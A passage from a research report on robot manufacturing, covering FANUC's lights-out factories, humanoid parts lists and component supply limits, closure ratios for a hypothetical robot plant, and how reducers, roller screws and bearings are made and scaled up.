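| Drive electronics and controllers | Assembles and tests them; makes the cabinets |
| Arm structure | Machines and paints the parts |
| Plastic parts | Moulds them on its own machines |
| Reducers, bearings, magnets, chips | No factory listed |

FANUC therefore probably buys its reducers, bearings, magnets and chips. This inference is fairly strong because the profile lists even a paint shop and a mould shop, and would be much less likely to omit a reducer plant. The die-casting factory makes motor parts, so the rough castings for the arms may also come from outside. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) says the company buys parts from several suppliers and keeps stocks to protect production, but it does not name the suppliers.

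Fanuc has some small closed cycles. Its injection moulding machines shape plastic parts for motors, amplifiers and controllers, and the machines themselves run on Fanuc motors and controllers. Freitas and Merkle give a similar example from Mazak, whose automated systems machine components for the same kinds of machine tool that make up the systems. They add that Yaskawa, another Japanese robot maker, uses robots to make robot parts.

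But these production loops are not fully closed. Interempresas' *FANUC dyed yellow technology*, an undated trade report on a visit to the company, describes machine tools from Mazak, Makino, Hitachi Seiki and DMG in Fanuc's machining plant. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, traces the unattended operation partly to a material-handling system created by Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric, and complains that other reports on the unmanned factory mention only the robots. Fanuc would need these suppliers, as well as those of its reducers and bearings, to copy its own factories.

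### Fifty robots a day for thirty days

According to an often-repeated claim, Fanuc's robots build 50 robots in each 24-hour shift and can run unsupervised for 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) repeats this as "one estimate" and includes a Fanuc manager who recalls that the company made its lights-out methods known in 2001. Wheeler's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2015) goes further, describing a complex of 22 factories where robots produce other robots with no humans present.

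The figure of fifty robots a day, or about 1,500 a month, is long out of date. Interempresas reported 2,500 a month, apparently before 2010, since it treats as still active a joint venture between Fanuc and General Electric that the two companies dissolved in 2009. A notice from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), written during the recovery from the coronavirus pandemic, gives an output of about 8,000 a month and a capacity of 11,000.

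The 30 days almost certainly refer to machining. Thirty days of 24 hours make 720 hours, and Fanuc's own timeline records that in 2002 it put into use "robot cells" capable of 720 hours of continuous unmanned operation. Interempresas explains what these did. In the 1980s, workers clamped parts to pallets in advance, and the machines could work through the pallets for 24 hours. Taller pallet stores extended this to 72 hours in the 1990s, but longer runs required more clamping by hand. The robot cell removed that limit because a robot with a camera could pick up a loose part and load it into the fixture itself. (Freitas and Merkle give 72 hours for the 2002 cell, which looks like a mix-up with the earlier generation or a missing zero.)

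A record for loading and cutting metal seems to have been retold as one for building whole robots. Neither Fanuc's timeline nor Interempresas describes 30 unattended days of final assembly.

Fanuc now controls the temperature and humidity of its machining factory at Tsukuba, partly to protect its workers from heatstroke. This makes a well-known detail out of date. Wheeler quotes a Fanuc vice president in America who said the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

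### How many people it takes

McKinsey has put the staff of a Fanuc robot plant at four workers per shift, but this counts only the people who watch over one production area. Fanuc as a whole had 10,113 employees in March 2025, 4,793 of them at the parent company, and this total includes everyone who designs, sells, makes and repairs its products. Neither figure measures the labour needed to make a robot.

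Fortune's figures for 1987 imply that Fanuc had roughly 400 production workers and a little over 400 robots. Interempresas gives a later count of about 400 production employees and 1,180 robots. Monthly motor production rose from 18,000 to 80,000 over the same period. If both counts cover the same operations, which is uncertain, Fanuc nearly tripled its robots and more than quadrupled its motor output without adding production staff. This is strong evidence that robots can replace a great deal of repetitive work on a well-established product.

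Automation did not shrink Fanuc's workforce, which grew by 60% from 6,327 people in March 2016 to March 2025. More than 30% of employees are engineers, and over 2,300 people provide customer service and support worldwide. Fanuc stocks more than 17,000 types of repair part and says it can do over 16,000 kinds of repair. A growing stock of robots would need more service and repair work every year, most of it done far from the factories that visitors see.

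The people who remain in the factory mostly deal with problems. In *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, Yamafuji (2009) notes that even where machines do all the direct work, someone has to restore the line after a fault. He calls this post "a human island" and proposes intelligent robots to fill it. Until they can, a factory can run unattended only if faults are very rare. Wheeler reports that one American builder of automated systems approves a machine for continuous operation only if at most about one part in a million would fall outside its specification.

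Failures during unattended production can be expensive. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) describes a small machine shop where a die broke one night during a run of parts in an expensive alloy. The machine could not raise an alarm, and the scrap wiped out the quarter's profit. In the same article, an IBM manager recalls that the company once expected to assemble printers without people. It found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money", and that it benefited more from spending the money on products that were easier to assemble.

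People may have remained in factories over the last 45 years because no machine could do their work, or because replacing them would have cost more than it was worth, as IBM found with its printers. It is hard to tell these cases apart by observing working factories. Cheaper and more versatile robots would fairly quickly take over the jobs that had been too expensive to automate, but automating the jobs that no machine can do would require better technology.

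### The humanoid plants of 2026

Humanoid makers have begun to build robots in large numbers, but much less automation is on record at their factories. The best-documented case is UBTECH's Liuzhou factory, where the company's own humanoids move materials. TechRadar's *China's UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* also mentions driverless vehicles there. People or fixed arms apparently do the assembly.

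The factory's headline rate is one robot every ten minutes. At that rate, the planned annual output of 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours. One eight-hour shift, five days a week for 50 weeks, provides 2,000 hours, so the plan doesn't require lights-out operation. A line that kept the same pace day and night would make more than 52,000 robots a year.

The ten-minute interval also does not measure the labour in each robot. A line with 60 stations, each taking ten minutes, would finish a robot every ten minutes but put ten hours of work into each one. Low demand is another reason to treat the figure as capacity rather than actual output. According to Gasgoo, UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the Liuzhou factory could make robots at more than five times the rate the company was selling them.

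UBTECH chose a flexible layout of arms, carts and rotating workbenches over a fixed assembly line so that it could build different models side by side. That probably makes sense while designs are changing fast. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, the American company Figure had finished designing its next humanoid, the Figure 04, by the time it announced its 1,000th Figure 03, and the Figure 03 cost 90% less than the model before it. Fanuc, by contrast, could spend two decades refining how it made one kind of cabinet. A firm that replaces its product after a thousand units has little time to recover the cost of specialised machines, so it has reason to use people, or robots that can learn a new task quickly.

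Robot assembly can grow quickly. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT raised its daily capacity from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, doubling it about every eight days. It also reports that PrimeBOT made its 10,000th humanoid two weeks after its 5,000th. That is about 357 a day, so either capacity had risen well beyond 240 or the total includes robots made elsewhere.

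Xinhua does not mention who assembles the robots. An increase this fast more likely came from extra workers and workstations than from new automation, which took Fanuc years to get right. The increase also suggests that final assembly does not limit the supply of humanoids, at least for a design that is ready for production. To build 24 times as many robots a day, PrimeBOT needed 24 times as many motors, reducers, bearings and circuit boards, from its suppliers or stock.

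## What a robot factory buys in

Published parts lists show roughly which parts a humanoid needs, what they cost and how many are made worldwide, but the data are poor. CSET's *RFI Response*, which the Georgetown University research centre submitted to a US government inquiry into robot imports, says it is "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robots and their components, partly because there is no standard bill of materials.

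### A humanoid's bill of materials

A bill of materials lists every part in a product, with quantities. Denain and Rivière compiled one for a low- to medium-priced humanoid without very dexterous hands. That robot has 6 planetary reducers, 4 cycloidal reducers and, judging by their supply figures, 12 strain wave reducers. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) assumes a different design, with 16 rotary actuators that all use strain wave reducers and 14 linear actuators that use planetary roller screws. It also has simple hands with six degrees of freedom, a depth camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The bank put the cost of the parts at about $35,000 by the end of 2025, if most of them came from China.

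Both lists are reasonable, because designers have not settled on one layout. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports no dominant design for the joints, sensors, frame or battery.

In the available cost breakdowns, most of the money goes to the parts that move the robot. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) projects each component's share of the cost for 2030, when the bank expects a robot's parts to cost less than $17,000. McKinsey gives ranges for these shares in robots whose parts now cost $30,000 to $150,000.

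| Part of the robot | Bank of America Institute, 2030 | McKinsey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body actuators | 51% | 40–60%, with hand actuators |
| Hands | 19% | Divided between actuators and sensors |
| Computing and control | 10% | 10–15% |
| Cameras and other sensors | 4% | 10–20% |
| Battery and power | 4% | 5–10% |
| Frame | Not separate | 5–10% |
| Other | 12% | 10–15% |

Hands account for much of the spread in total cost. Bezold and colleagues priced parts bought in small numbers in Europe and found that the most sophisticated hands, with about 24 degrees of freedom, easily cost more than $70,000, which is twice what the bank allows for a whole robot. They also found high-quality actuator parts cost up to ten times as much as cheap ones, which can move a demonstration robot but are not good enough for industrial work. A $35,000 robot and a $150,000 robot may therefore look similar but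 have very different working lives.

The frame makes up far more of a robot's mass. The average humanoid weighs about 60 kilograms, according to Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*. CRU's *The next commodity battleground* estimates that a robot contains 17 to 25 kilograms of aluminium, 4 to 8 of copper, 4 to 8 of battery metals and 1 to 2 of rare earths. The rest is steel, plastics and other components. The industry guide Humanoid.guide (2026) attributes 56% of the mass to aluminium alloys and PEEK, a strong, heat-resistant plastic. That would be 34 kilograms in a 60-kilogram robot, so CRU's aluminium figure would leave at least 9 for PEEK. This seems high, because PEEK costs five to ten times as much as ordinary industrial plastics, according to Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026). The two estimates probably describe different designs.

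### How many humanoids the world's parts could equip

Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoids the world could build each year if robot makers got all of the current output of each component. They divided each component's yearly output by the number each robot needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at 6 per robot. It also makes 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for the same number of humanoids at 4 per robot.

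| Component | Humanoids a year that world output could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

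Every robot needs all its parts, so the part with the lowest ceiling limits how many robots can be made. That limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

Several other parts are too plentiful to limit robot production in practice. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, though the special bearings used in robot joints are a small share of all bearings. It also makes 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. CSET gives 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours as typical for a humanoid, so current battery output could equip at least 500 million humanoids a year.

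The ceilings could be too high or too low. Car makers, machine builders and other customers will go on buying the same components, which leaves fewer for robots. But many manufacturers do not publish their output, so Denain and Rivière regard several of their supply figures as lower bounds.

Standard parts also may not fit the robot. Elon Musk told analysts in 2026 that Tesla's Optimus humanoid has "no existing supply chain" because everything on it is new, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes, so the world's output of catalogue servo motors is a poor guide to how many Optimus robots Tesla could build.

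The scarcest part depends on the robot's design. The bank's robot needs 16 strain wave reducers and no planetary or cycloidal ones, so the supply of reducers would limit production to 750,000 robots a year instead of 500,000, but it also needs 14 roller screws.

Cycloidal reducers are scarcer than strain wave reducers in Denain and Rivière's figures, but McKinsey considers strain wave reducers the greater risk because few firms make them and cycloidal reducers are easier to produce in quantity. The two judgements are compatible because the first concerns present output and the second concerns how easily output could grow, which matters more for a long build-up.

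### What dexterous hands would change

Finger joints need many small actuators. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Optimus and another 50 in its latest pair of hands, while Denain and Rivière put the number at roughly 50 in each hand. If each hand actuator needed a strain wave reducer, 50 hand actuators would raise the number of these reducers per robot from 12 to 62, and the supply of reducers would limit production to about 194,000 robots a year instead of 1 million. With 100 hand actuators, the limit would be about 107,000.

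The real effect could be smaller, since some hands use other gears or pull the fingers with cables. It could also be larger, because factories that make reducers for arms and legs may be unable to switch to the much smaller ones used in fingers.

Hands also wear out, and Roland Berger reports that advanced ones last less than a year in volume applications. A million working robots would then need more than a million replacement pairs a year, which a ceiling for new robots does not account for.

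Denain and Rivière doubt that this will slow the early growth of the industry. Warehouse work and light manufacturing often don't need a full hand, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed precise tasks with simple grippers and better software. The bank estimates that even a hand with six degrees of freedom can do 60 to 70% of what a human hand does. It is unclear whether the remaining 30 to 40% includes the work of making robots.

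### One factory, four closure ratios

A closure ratio is the share of its own needs that a production system can supply. A hypothetical plant makes and assembles all the parts of a humanoid except the reducers, magnets and chips, which it buys. This is more than most robot makers attempt. Each robot weighs 60 kilograms and has 22 reducers (Denain and Rivière's figure) and $35,000 worth of parts (the bank's figure).

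The plant also buys metal, plastic and other raw materials. The ratios for mass, cost and part types cover only finished parts, because counting raw materials as outside supplies would make closure by mass zero for any factory without its own mine.

If the robot's 22 reducers average 0.4 kilograms each, together they weigh about 9 kilograms. Magnets add 2 kilograms, the top of CRU's range for rare earths, and chips add perhaps 0.2. The plant buys in about 11 of the robot's 60 kilograms, so closure by mass is 82%.

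If each reducer costs $240, the magnets $200 and the chips $3,500, the plant buys in about $9,000 worth of parts, and closure by cost is 74%. The chip figure is 10% of the total cost, between the 5% that Humanoid.guide gives for semiconductors and the upper end of McKinsey's range for computing and control.

**Part types.** If the robot has 1,000 kinds of part and the plant buys 100 of them (5 sizes of reducer, 10 shapes of magnet and 85 kinds of chip), closure by part types is 90%. This figure is especially easy to change. If the plant also bought 150 kinds of small component, such as resistors and capacitors, instead of making them, closure by part types would fall to 75%, while closure by mass would hardly change.

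**Labour hours** require the most guesswork. Denain and Rivière report that the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at its RoboFab factory and aims to build 10,000 robots a year there. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that is 100 hours of assembly labour per robot. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the newsletter evidenceengineering, describes a leaner line in Foshan, China, that has 24 stages and completes a humanoid every 30 minutes. With one worker at each stage, that would be only 12 hours per robot.

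Suppose that every $30 of parts cost represents an hour of work somewhere in the supply chain, including mines and machine builders. The parts then take about 1,170 hours. About 300 of these go into the reducers, magnets and chips, all outside the plant. The other 870 go into parts that the plant makes itself, using materials, energy and machinery that it buys. If a third of those 870 hours are done inside the plant, it contributes 290 hours, plus 100 for assembly. That is 390 hours out of about 1,270, a closure of 31%. With the Foshan figure for assembly, closure would be about 25%.

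| Measure | Whole robot | From outside the plant | Closure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 60 kg | 11 kg | 82% |
| Cost of parts | $35,000 | $9,000 | 74% |
| Part types | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Labour hours | 1,270 | 880 | 31% |

The labour figure is so low mainly because two-thirds of the work behind the plant's own parts happens at its suppliers of materials, energy and machinery. Counting that work as the plant's own would raise the figure to 76%, close to the figure for cost. The lower figure is more useful for assessing a robot workforce, which would also have to do the work of the mines and machine builders.

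Changing what the plant buys also affects the ratios very differently. Humanoid.guide puts planetary roller screws at about 20% of the cost of parts. If the plant bought those too, closure by cost would fall from 74% to 54%, but closure by part types would fall by less than one percentage point.

Even the price of other parts can change the ratio. Humanoid.guide expects the total cost of parts to fall by 77% by 2045, while the share of semiconductors rises from 5% to 24%. If the parts cost $100 at the start, spending on chips would rise only from $5 to about $5.50. For a plant that made everything except its chips, closure by cost would fall from 95% to 76%, even though it bought much the same chips as before.

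### A high ratio and a missing magnet

All four ratios are averages over many parts, but output depends on the scarcest part. Suppose the plant starts making its own reducers and chips, so that only the magnets, worth $200, still come from outside. Closure by cost is then 99.4%, but if the magnet supplier stops shipping, robot production stops, at least until engineers redesign the motors.

Small, cheap parts are at least easy to store. Magnets for 10,000 robots would weigh 20 tons and cost $2 million, so a robot maker could keep a year's supply. But a stockpile only delays a shortage, and an industry that doubles its output every year uses up its stocks faster and faster.

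### Supply, substitutes and the suppliers' own purchases

Parts counts cover a single year, and some supplies can grow much faster than others. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028, because making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision that chips do. New mines take much longer. Those that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.9 years to open, according to S&P Global. Suppliers may also hesitate to expand for robot makers, whose orders are small and varied. If demand changes in industries such as aerospace, where many suppliers have their main customers, CSET expects them to serve those customers first.

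Designers can also avoid a scarce part. The bank suggests that some robots will use ball screws instead of roller screws, or rotary actuators throughout, and that planetary reducers, which are cheaper and withstand impacts better, could replace strain wave reducers in the legs. Even if designers could swap all three types of reducer freely, the world's supply of 17 million a year would equip about 770,000 robots with 22 each, only about 50% more than the present ceiling.

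A parts list also leaves out the machines and materials that suppliers buy. The bank says that mass-producing roller screws and strain wave reducers requires high-precision grinding machines, and that a few European and Japanese companies dominate that market. If the plant took over its reducer supplier, its closure by cost would rise from 74% to 89%, but it would then have to buy the grinding machines.

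## Making gears, screws and bearings for robot joints

A robot maker that took over its reducer supplier would acquire lathes, furnaces and gear-cutting machines, and would have to make steel parts accurate to a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A human hair is roughly 70 micrometres thick.

### How a strain wave gear works

A strain wave gear, also called a harmonic reducer, gets a large reduction from a single pair of toothed rings because one of the rings bends. Harmonic Drive's *Strain Wave Gearing*, a guide from a leading maker, lists three parts. The wave generator is an oval cam inside a thin ball bearing that takes the cam's shape. The flexspline, a thin-walled steel cup with teeth on the outside of its rim, fits around the wave generator. The circular spline, a rigid ring with teeth on the inside, surrounds both.

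The cam pushes the flexspline's teeth into the rigid ring at two opposite points, and elsewhere the teeth stay clear of each other. As the motor turns the cam, these two points travel round the ring. Suppose that the flexspline has 200 teeth and the rigid ring, which cannot turn, has 202. In one turn of the cam, each meshing point passes all 202 teeth of the rigid ring. Every one of them has to meet a tooth of the flexspline, which has only 200, so the flexspline ends the turn two teeth behind where it started. Two teeth out of 200 is a hundredth of a turn. In general,

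ratio = F / (R − F) = 200 / (202 − 200) = 100,

where F is the number of teeth on the flexspline and R the number on the rigid ring. The output turns in the opposite direction to the motor.

The flexspline's rim bends only slightly. Engineers describe the size of gear teeth by the module, the gear's diameter divided by its number of teeth. With a module of 0.3 millimetres, a 200-tooth flexspline is 60 millimetres across and the rigid ring is 60.6, so the rim has to bend outwards by about 0.3 millimetres at each end of the oval. Each point on the rim bends this way twice per turn of the motor, or 240,000 times an hour at 2,000 turns a minute, so the steel has to resist fatigue as well as wear.

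### The alternatives, and which joints use them

In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft makes a lobed disc wobble inside a ring of pins. If the disc has 39 lobes and the ring 40 pins, each turn of the shaft moves the disc back by one lobe, a ratio of 39 to 1. Many pins share the load, so the reducer withstands shocks well. The RV type adds a small planetary stage in front to raise the ratio. In a planetary reducer, a central gear drives several others that roll around the inside of a toothed ring. One stage gives only a modest reduction, so high ratios need several stages.

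*行業概覽* (Industry Overview) (China Insights Consultancy, 2026) compares the three. Laifual Drive, a Chinese maker of strain wave gears, commissioned the research for its share prospectus.

| | Strain wave | Cycloidal (RV) | Planetary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash, arcminutes | Under 0.5 | Under 1 | 5–10 |
| Torque, newton-metres | 0.5–1,000 | 100–28,000 | 10–10,000 |
| Ratio | 30–160 | 30–250 | 3–512 |

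Backlash is the free play in a gear when it changes direction, measured in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). At the end of a 70-centimetre arm, half an arcminute of play lets the hand move by 0.1 millimetres, while 10 arcminutes let it move by 2 millimetres. The larger movement may not matter when a robot is carrying boxes, but it does when the robot is fitting a bearing into its housing.

A planetary roller screw has threaded rollers between the screw and the nut, and it converts rotation into a straight push. In an ideal screw that advances 5 millimetres per turn, a torque of 1 newton-metre produces a push of 2π / 0.005, or about 1,260 newtons, enough to hold up 128 kilograms. The rollers touch the threads over a larger area than balls would, so a roller screw carries more load than a ball screw of the same size.

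Sources disagree about which parts go in which humanoid joints. China Insights Consultancy puts about 20 strain wave gears in a humanoid, mostly in the wrists, elbows, hips and shoulders. MTDCNC's *Junker grinding and threading technologies power precision motion in humanoid robotics*, a trade article, puts ball and roller screws in the knees, hips, elbows, ankles and even the spine. Denain and Rivière put cycloidal reducers in the elbows. Some of these claims are marketing, but designers can build an elbow in any of these ways. Industrial robots are more standardized. A six-axis arm has on average three strain wave gears in its lighter joints, with RV reducers in the base and shoulder.

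### Cutting teeth into a thin steel cup

*Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers*, from the German machine tool builder EMAG, describes how factories make the most difficult part of a strain wave gear. A lathe first cuts a blank of nickel-chromium-molybdenum steel to its rough shape. Factories then harden the blank, temper it, cool it in liquid nitrogen and temper it again. The deep cooling completes changes in the steel that could otherwise alter the part's size later. A second lathe operation finishes the main surfaces, hot oil relieves the remaining stress, and fine abrasive stones hone the bore. A machine cuts the teeth after these steps.

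Heat-treating the flexspline before cutting its teeth keeps the furnace from distorting them. A carbide cutter can still cut the hardened part because it is only moderately hard, at 38 to 42 on the Rockwell C scale. Planetary gears need a harder surface. EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots* gives the opposite order for them: cutting the teeth, hardening them, then correcting them by grinding or another finishing process.

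Hobbing machines cut the teeth of flexsplines with a hob, a cutter shaped like a screw with notches across its thread. For a 200-tooth gear, a single-thread hob turns 200 times while the workpiece turns once, and the two spindles must stay in step throughout. Even good motors turn slightly unevenly because their magnets interact with the windings, so EMAG's controller corrects for this.

The flexspline's wall is less than a millimetre thick, so ordinary clamping jaws would squeeze it out of round, and when released it would spring back with its teeth in the wrong places. EMAG instead holds it from the inside with a mandrel that expands evenly under hydraulic pressure. The finished flexspline may have a runout, or wobble as it turns, of no more than 5 micrometres, and the mandrel's own runout must not exceed 3 to 5 micrometres. Any variation in the wall's thickness or a metal chip left in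 the bore also causes errors in the teeth.

EMAG gives the tolerance for wave generators as 3 micrometres and warns that clamping force and the heat of grinding can both push the part out of tolerance. Its solution is one machine that turns, mills and grinds the part without unclamping it.

The cutting is automatic in all of these processes. The skilled work comes beforehand, when engineers choose the tooth shape, order special cutters from a toolmaker, set up the mandrel and program small corrections to the teeth. A factory that supplies humanoid makers has to repeat this work often because they change their designs every year, whereas a factory that makes the same gear for months rarely does.

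### Grinding a thread inside a hardened tube

The nut is the hardest part of a roller screw to make. In the inverted type that humanoids often use, it is a tube about 150 millimetres long with a 20-millimetre bore, threaded on the inside. EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts* describes how one is made from a forged or sawn blank. Two lathes shape it from either end while the steel is still soft. A furnace then hardens it to about 60 on the Rockwell scale, which distorts it. Another machine turns and grinds the outside true again, and that surface becomes the reference for the work inside. A lathe cuts most of the thread, and a grinder finishes it, leaving an error of less than 2 micrometres in the spacing between adjacent turns.

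A long, thin cutting bar that reaches into a nut's bore from one end bends and vibrates. EMAG's lathe grips the nut around its middle so that the machine can support the bar at both ends. The German firm Junker offers to grind the internal threads of nuts directly from the blank.

The nut also shows how machine builders remove manual work from a process. Long steel chips can wrap around the tool and jam it. Someone making single nuts can pull them out by hand, but this is too slow on a line making thousands. EMAG holds the nut upright so that the chips fall out, and uses a high-pressure jet of cutting fluid to help clear them. The first lathes collect blanks from a magazine and return the finished parts to it. The turning and grinding machine has a built-in loading gripper and measuring device.

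The shaft goes through similar stages. EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* describes finishing the outside of the shaft with abrasive wheels up to half a metre in diameter. The wheels wear away, so a factory that makes its own screws still needs a steady supply of new wheels.

### Balls, rollers and rings

Bearings are older products, so their manufacture is more automated. A press cuts steel wire into slugs and squeezes them into rough balls. After grinding and hardening, the balls roll for hours between grooved plates with a fine abrasive, a process called lapping. The plates press hardest on the largest balls and wear them down fastest, so the batch converges on one size. Rings start as forgings or lengths of tube, which machines turn, harden, grind and polish.

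Ordinary bearings are cheap. China Insights Consultancy puts the average price of China's bearing exports in 2024 at about $6.30 a kilogram. Robot joints need less common types. The ball bearing in a wave generator has rings thin enough to bend into an oval. In a crossed-roller bearing, the rollers run in a V-shaped groove, and to get them in, the maker has to split one ring or insert them through a hole that is then plugged. Makers sort the rollers by size before assembly, because rollers a few micrometres too large make the bearing stiff and rollers that are too small leave play.

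Reducer makers bring some work in-house, including the production of special bearings. Laifual Drive's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) says the company makes non-standard bearings and does its own heat treatment, which cuts its purchasing costs and the risk of late deliveries. A June press release from Laifual Drive (2026) adds that the company makes critical parts of its crossed-roller bearings. This noticeably raises a reducer factory's closure, measured by part types, though the steel and the machines still come from outside.

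### Matching, running-in and the labour that is left

Parts that are all within tolerance can still fit badly together. For example, two meshing gears may bind if both are at the large end of their permitted range. Makers therefore often measure the parts and pair those whose errors cancel. After assembly, they run the gears under load so that the surfaces wear into each other, then check play, friction and noise. Laifual Drive's *Meeting the Heavy-Duty Demand* lists tolerance matching, flexspline deformation and keeping inspection records as obstacles to mass-producing large strain wave gears.

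Matching gears is probably easier to automate than it sounds, since it consists of measurement and arithmetic. Buchholz et al. (2026) study the harder problem of reusing worn gears. Each worn gear has its own history and several kinds of error at once, whereas new gears from one production line vary much less. The paper calls for methods that use a gear's measured shape to predict how well it will work with a given partner.

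Laifual Drive says it runs both traditional and fully automated production lines. Its accounts allow a rough estimate of the labour it still uses per reducer. In June 2026 its 144 research staff were 18.8% of its employees, which implies a total of about 766. It made 256,900 reducers in the first half of the year. If each employee worked 1,000 hours in that period, the company used about 3 hours of labour per reducer, or 2.4 without the research staff. Longer hours would raise the figure, but some employees make joint modules and robot arms, so not all of the time went into reducers.

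At that rate, making 20 reducers takes roughly 50 to 60 hours. The estimates for assembling a whole humanoid ranged from 12 to 100 hours, so making the reducers alone may take about as much factory labour as final assembly.

### The machines behind the parts

EMAG's gear-cutting machines need water-cooled spindles with magnets in their motors, a heavy base that damps vibration, and mandrels as accurate as the gears. Machine tools also use some of the same parts as robots. EMAG lists machine tools among the uses of planetary roller screws, and Harmonic Drive lists machine tools, measuring equipment and chip-making machines among the uses of strain wave gears.

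People can make accurate parts without a more accurate machine, which is how they were able to build the first accurate machines. One method is lapping, in which a worker rubs three metal plates together in alternating pairs until all three are flat, even though none was flat at the start. Another is to measure a machine's errors and have its controller correct for them, as EMAG's does with uneven motors. Robots could use both methods, but much of the final fitting of precision machines has traditionally depended on experienced people.

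Robot production needs only a small number of these machines. Laifual says its core components take less than 15 minutes each with an improved form of skiving, a process in which a tilted cutter peels metal from the turning gear. A machine that finishes one component every 15 minutes for 6,000 hours a year makes 24,000, enough for 1,200 humanoids with 20 reducers each. Making a million humanoids a year would take about 830 such machines for this step. In the NASA team's terms, qualitative closure is difficult because someone has to learn to build the machine, but throughput closure is much easier.

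Fast growth depends partly on how quickly new machines arrive, and the evidence on delivery times is indirect. Bank of America Institute warns that a few European and Japanese firms dominate precision grinding, which suggests long queues for machines if every reducer maker expanded at once. So far, waits for machines have not stopped the fastest-growing Chinese supplier from adding capacity every few months.

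### How fast suppliers are expanding

That supplier is Laifual Drive. Its *Laifual (03952.HK) Announces 2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports that its capacity rose from 39,600 reducers a month at the end of 2025 to 64,800 in July 2026, a rate that would double it in about ten months. The company aims for 80,000 a month by the end of the year. It used 95% of its capacity in the first half of 2026 and had more than 400,000 reducers on order at the end of July, about six months' work.

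Expansion is also fairly cheap. According to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*, Laifual planned to put 55% of the roughly HK$1.1 billion from its share sale into production, including capacity for another 800,000 reducers a year. If that money covers the whole expansion, each reducer of yearly capacity costs about $100, or $2,000 for the 20 in a humanoid. But Gasgoo also says that a new entrant needs at least three to five years of development and testing to reach stable mass production. Existing makers can expand in months, so most of the short-term growth will have to come from them.

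The largest Chinese maker, Leaderdrive, has been more cautious. It made about 434,000 strain wave gears in 2025, 72% more than in 2024, but this was only 68% of its capacity because it lacked orders for more. In July 2026 it postponed completion of a large new plant by two years, to the end of 2028. Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* reports that a month later the company was planning a second share listing to pay for more capacity and research.

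Other kinds of reducer are growing too. Liao (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* that the Taiwanese firm Apex Dynamics increased its profits by a double-digit percentage in the first half of 2026, with planetary reducers leading the growth. Cycloidal reducers, whose best-known maker is Japan's Nabtesco, were still a bigger business than strain wave gears among Chinese robot makers in 2025, at 1.6 billion yuan against 1.3 billion. China Insights Consultancy expects cycloidal reducers to grow far more slowly than strain wave gears because it expects most new demand to come from humanoids.

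In a forecast that a reducer maker paid for, shipments of strain wave gears to robot makers in China rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, or about 15-fold. Given who paid for it, the forecast should probably count as an optimistic case, though it implies a doubling every 15 months, which is slower than Laifual's recent pace. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold rise in the world's reducer output by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and a rise of 10 to 30 times plausible if demand for robots suddenly surged.

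Current output of strain wave gears is less certain than the growth rate. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 12 million a year. China Insights Consultancy values the 2025 world market for strain wave gears in robots at 3.3 billion yuan. At the average Chinese price of about 930 yuan, that is 3.6 million gears, and fewer if prices abroad are higher. At 12 gears each, 3.6 million would equip about 300,000 humanoids, while 12 million would equip a million. At 20 each, 3.6 million would equip 180,000. Gears for cars and other machines may explain some of the difference, but many of those would not fit a robot.

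### What a higher price buys

The research in the prospectus does not name Laifual's rivals, but its descriptions fit Leaderdrive, of Suzhou, and Harmonic Drive Systems, of Tokyo. Dividing revenue by units gives an average price for each company.

| Maker | Sold to robot makers in China, 2025 | Revenue, million yuan | Average price, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderdrive | 374,000 | 360 | 960 |
| Laifual | 291,000 | 167 | 570 |
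| Harmonic Drive Systems | 60,000 | 115 | 1,920 |

Some customers paid more than three times as much for a Japanese gear when they could have bought a Chinese one for 570 yuan. They presumably expected greater accuracy or a longer life, though larger sizes and an established name also raise the average Japanese price. Most customers did not think the difference was worth paying for. China Insights Consultancy says that only about two Chinese companies, including Laifual, can reliably meet the demands of humanoid robots and deliver in quantity.

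Test results are a better basis than prices for comparing components, and two revised Chinese standards may make such comparisons easier. The standards, the first major updates in over thirty years, set common terms, quality requirements and test procedures from April 2027. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) reports that Chinese makers are increasingly competing on performance, reliability and cost rather than market share.

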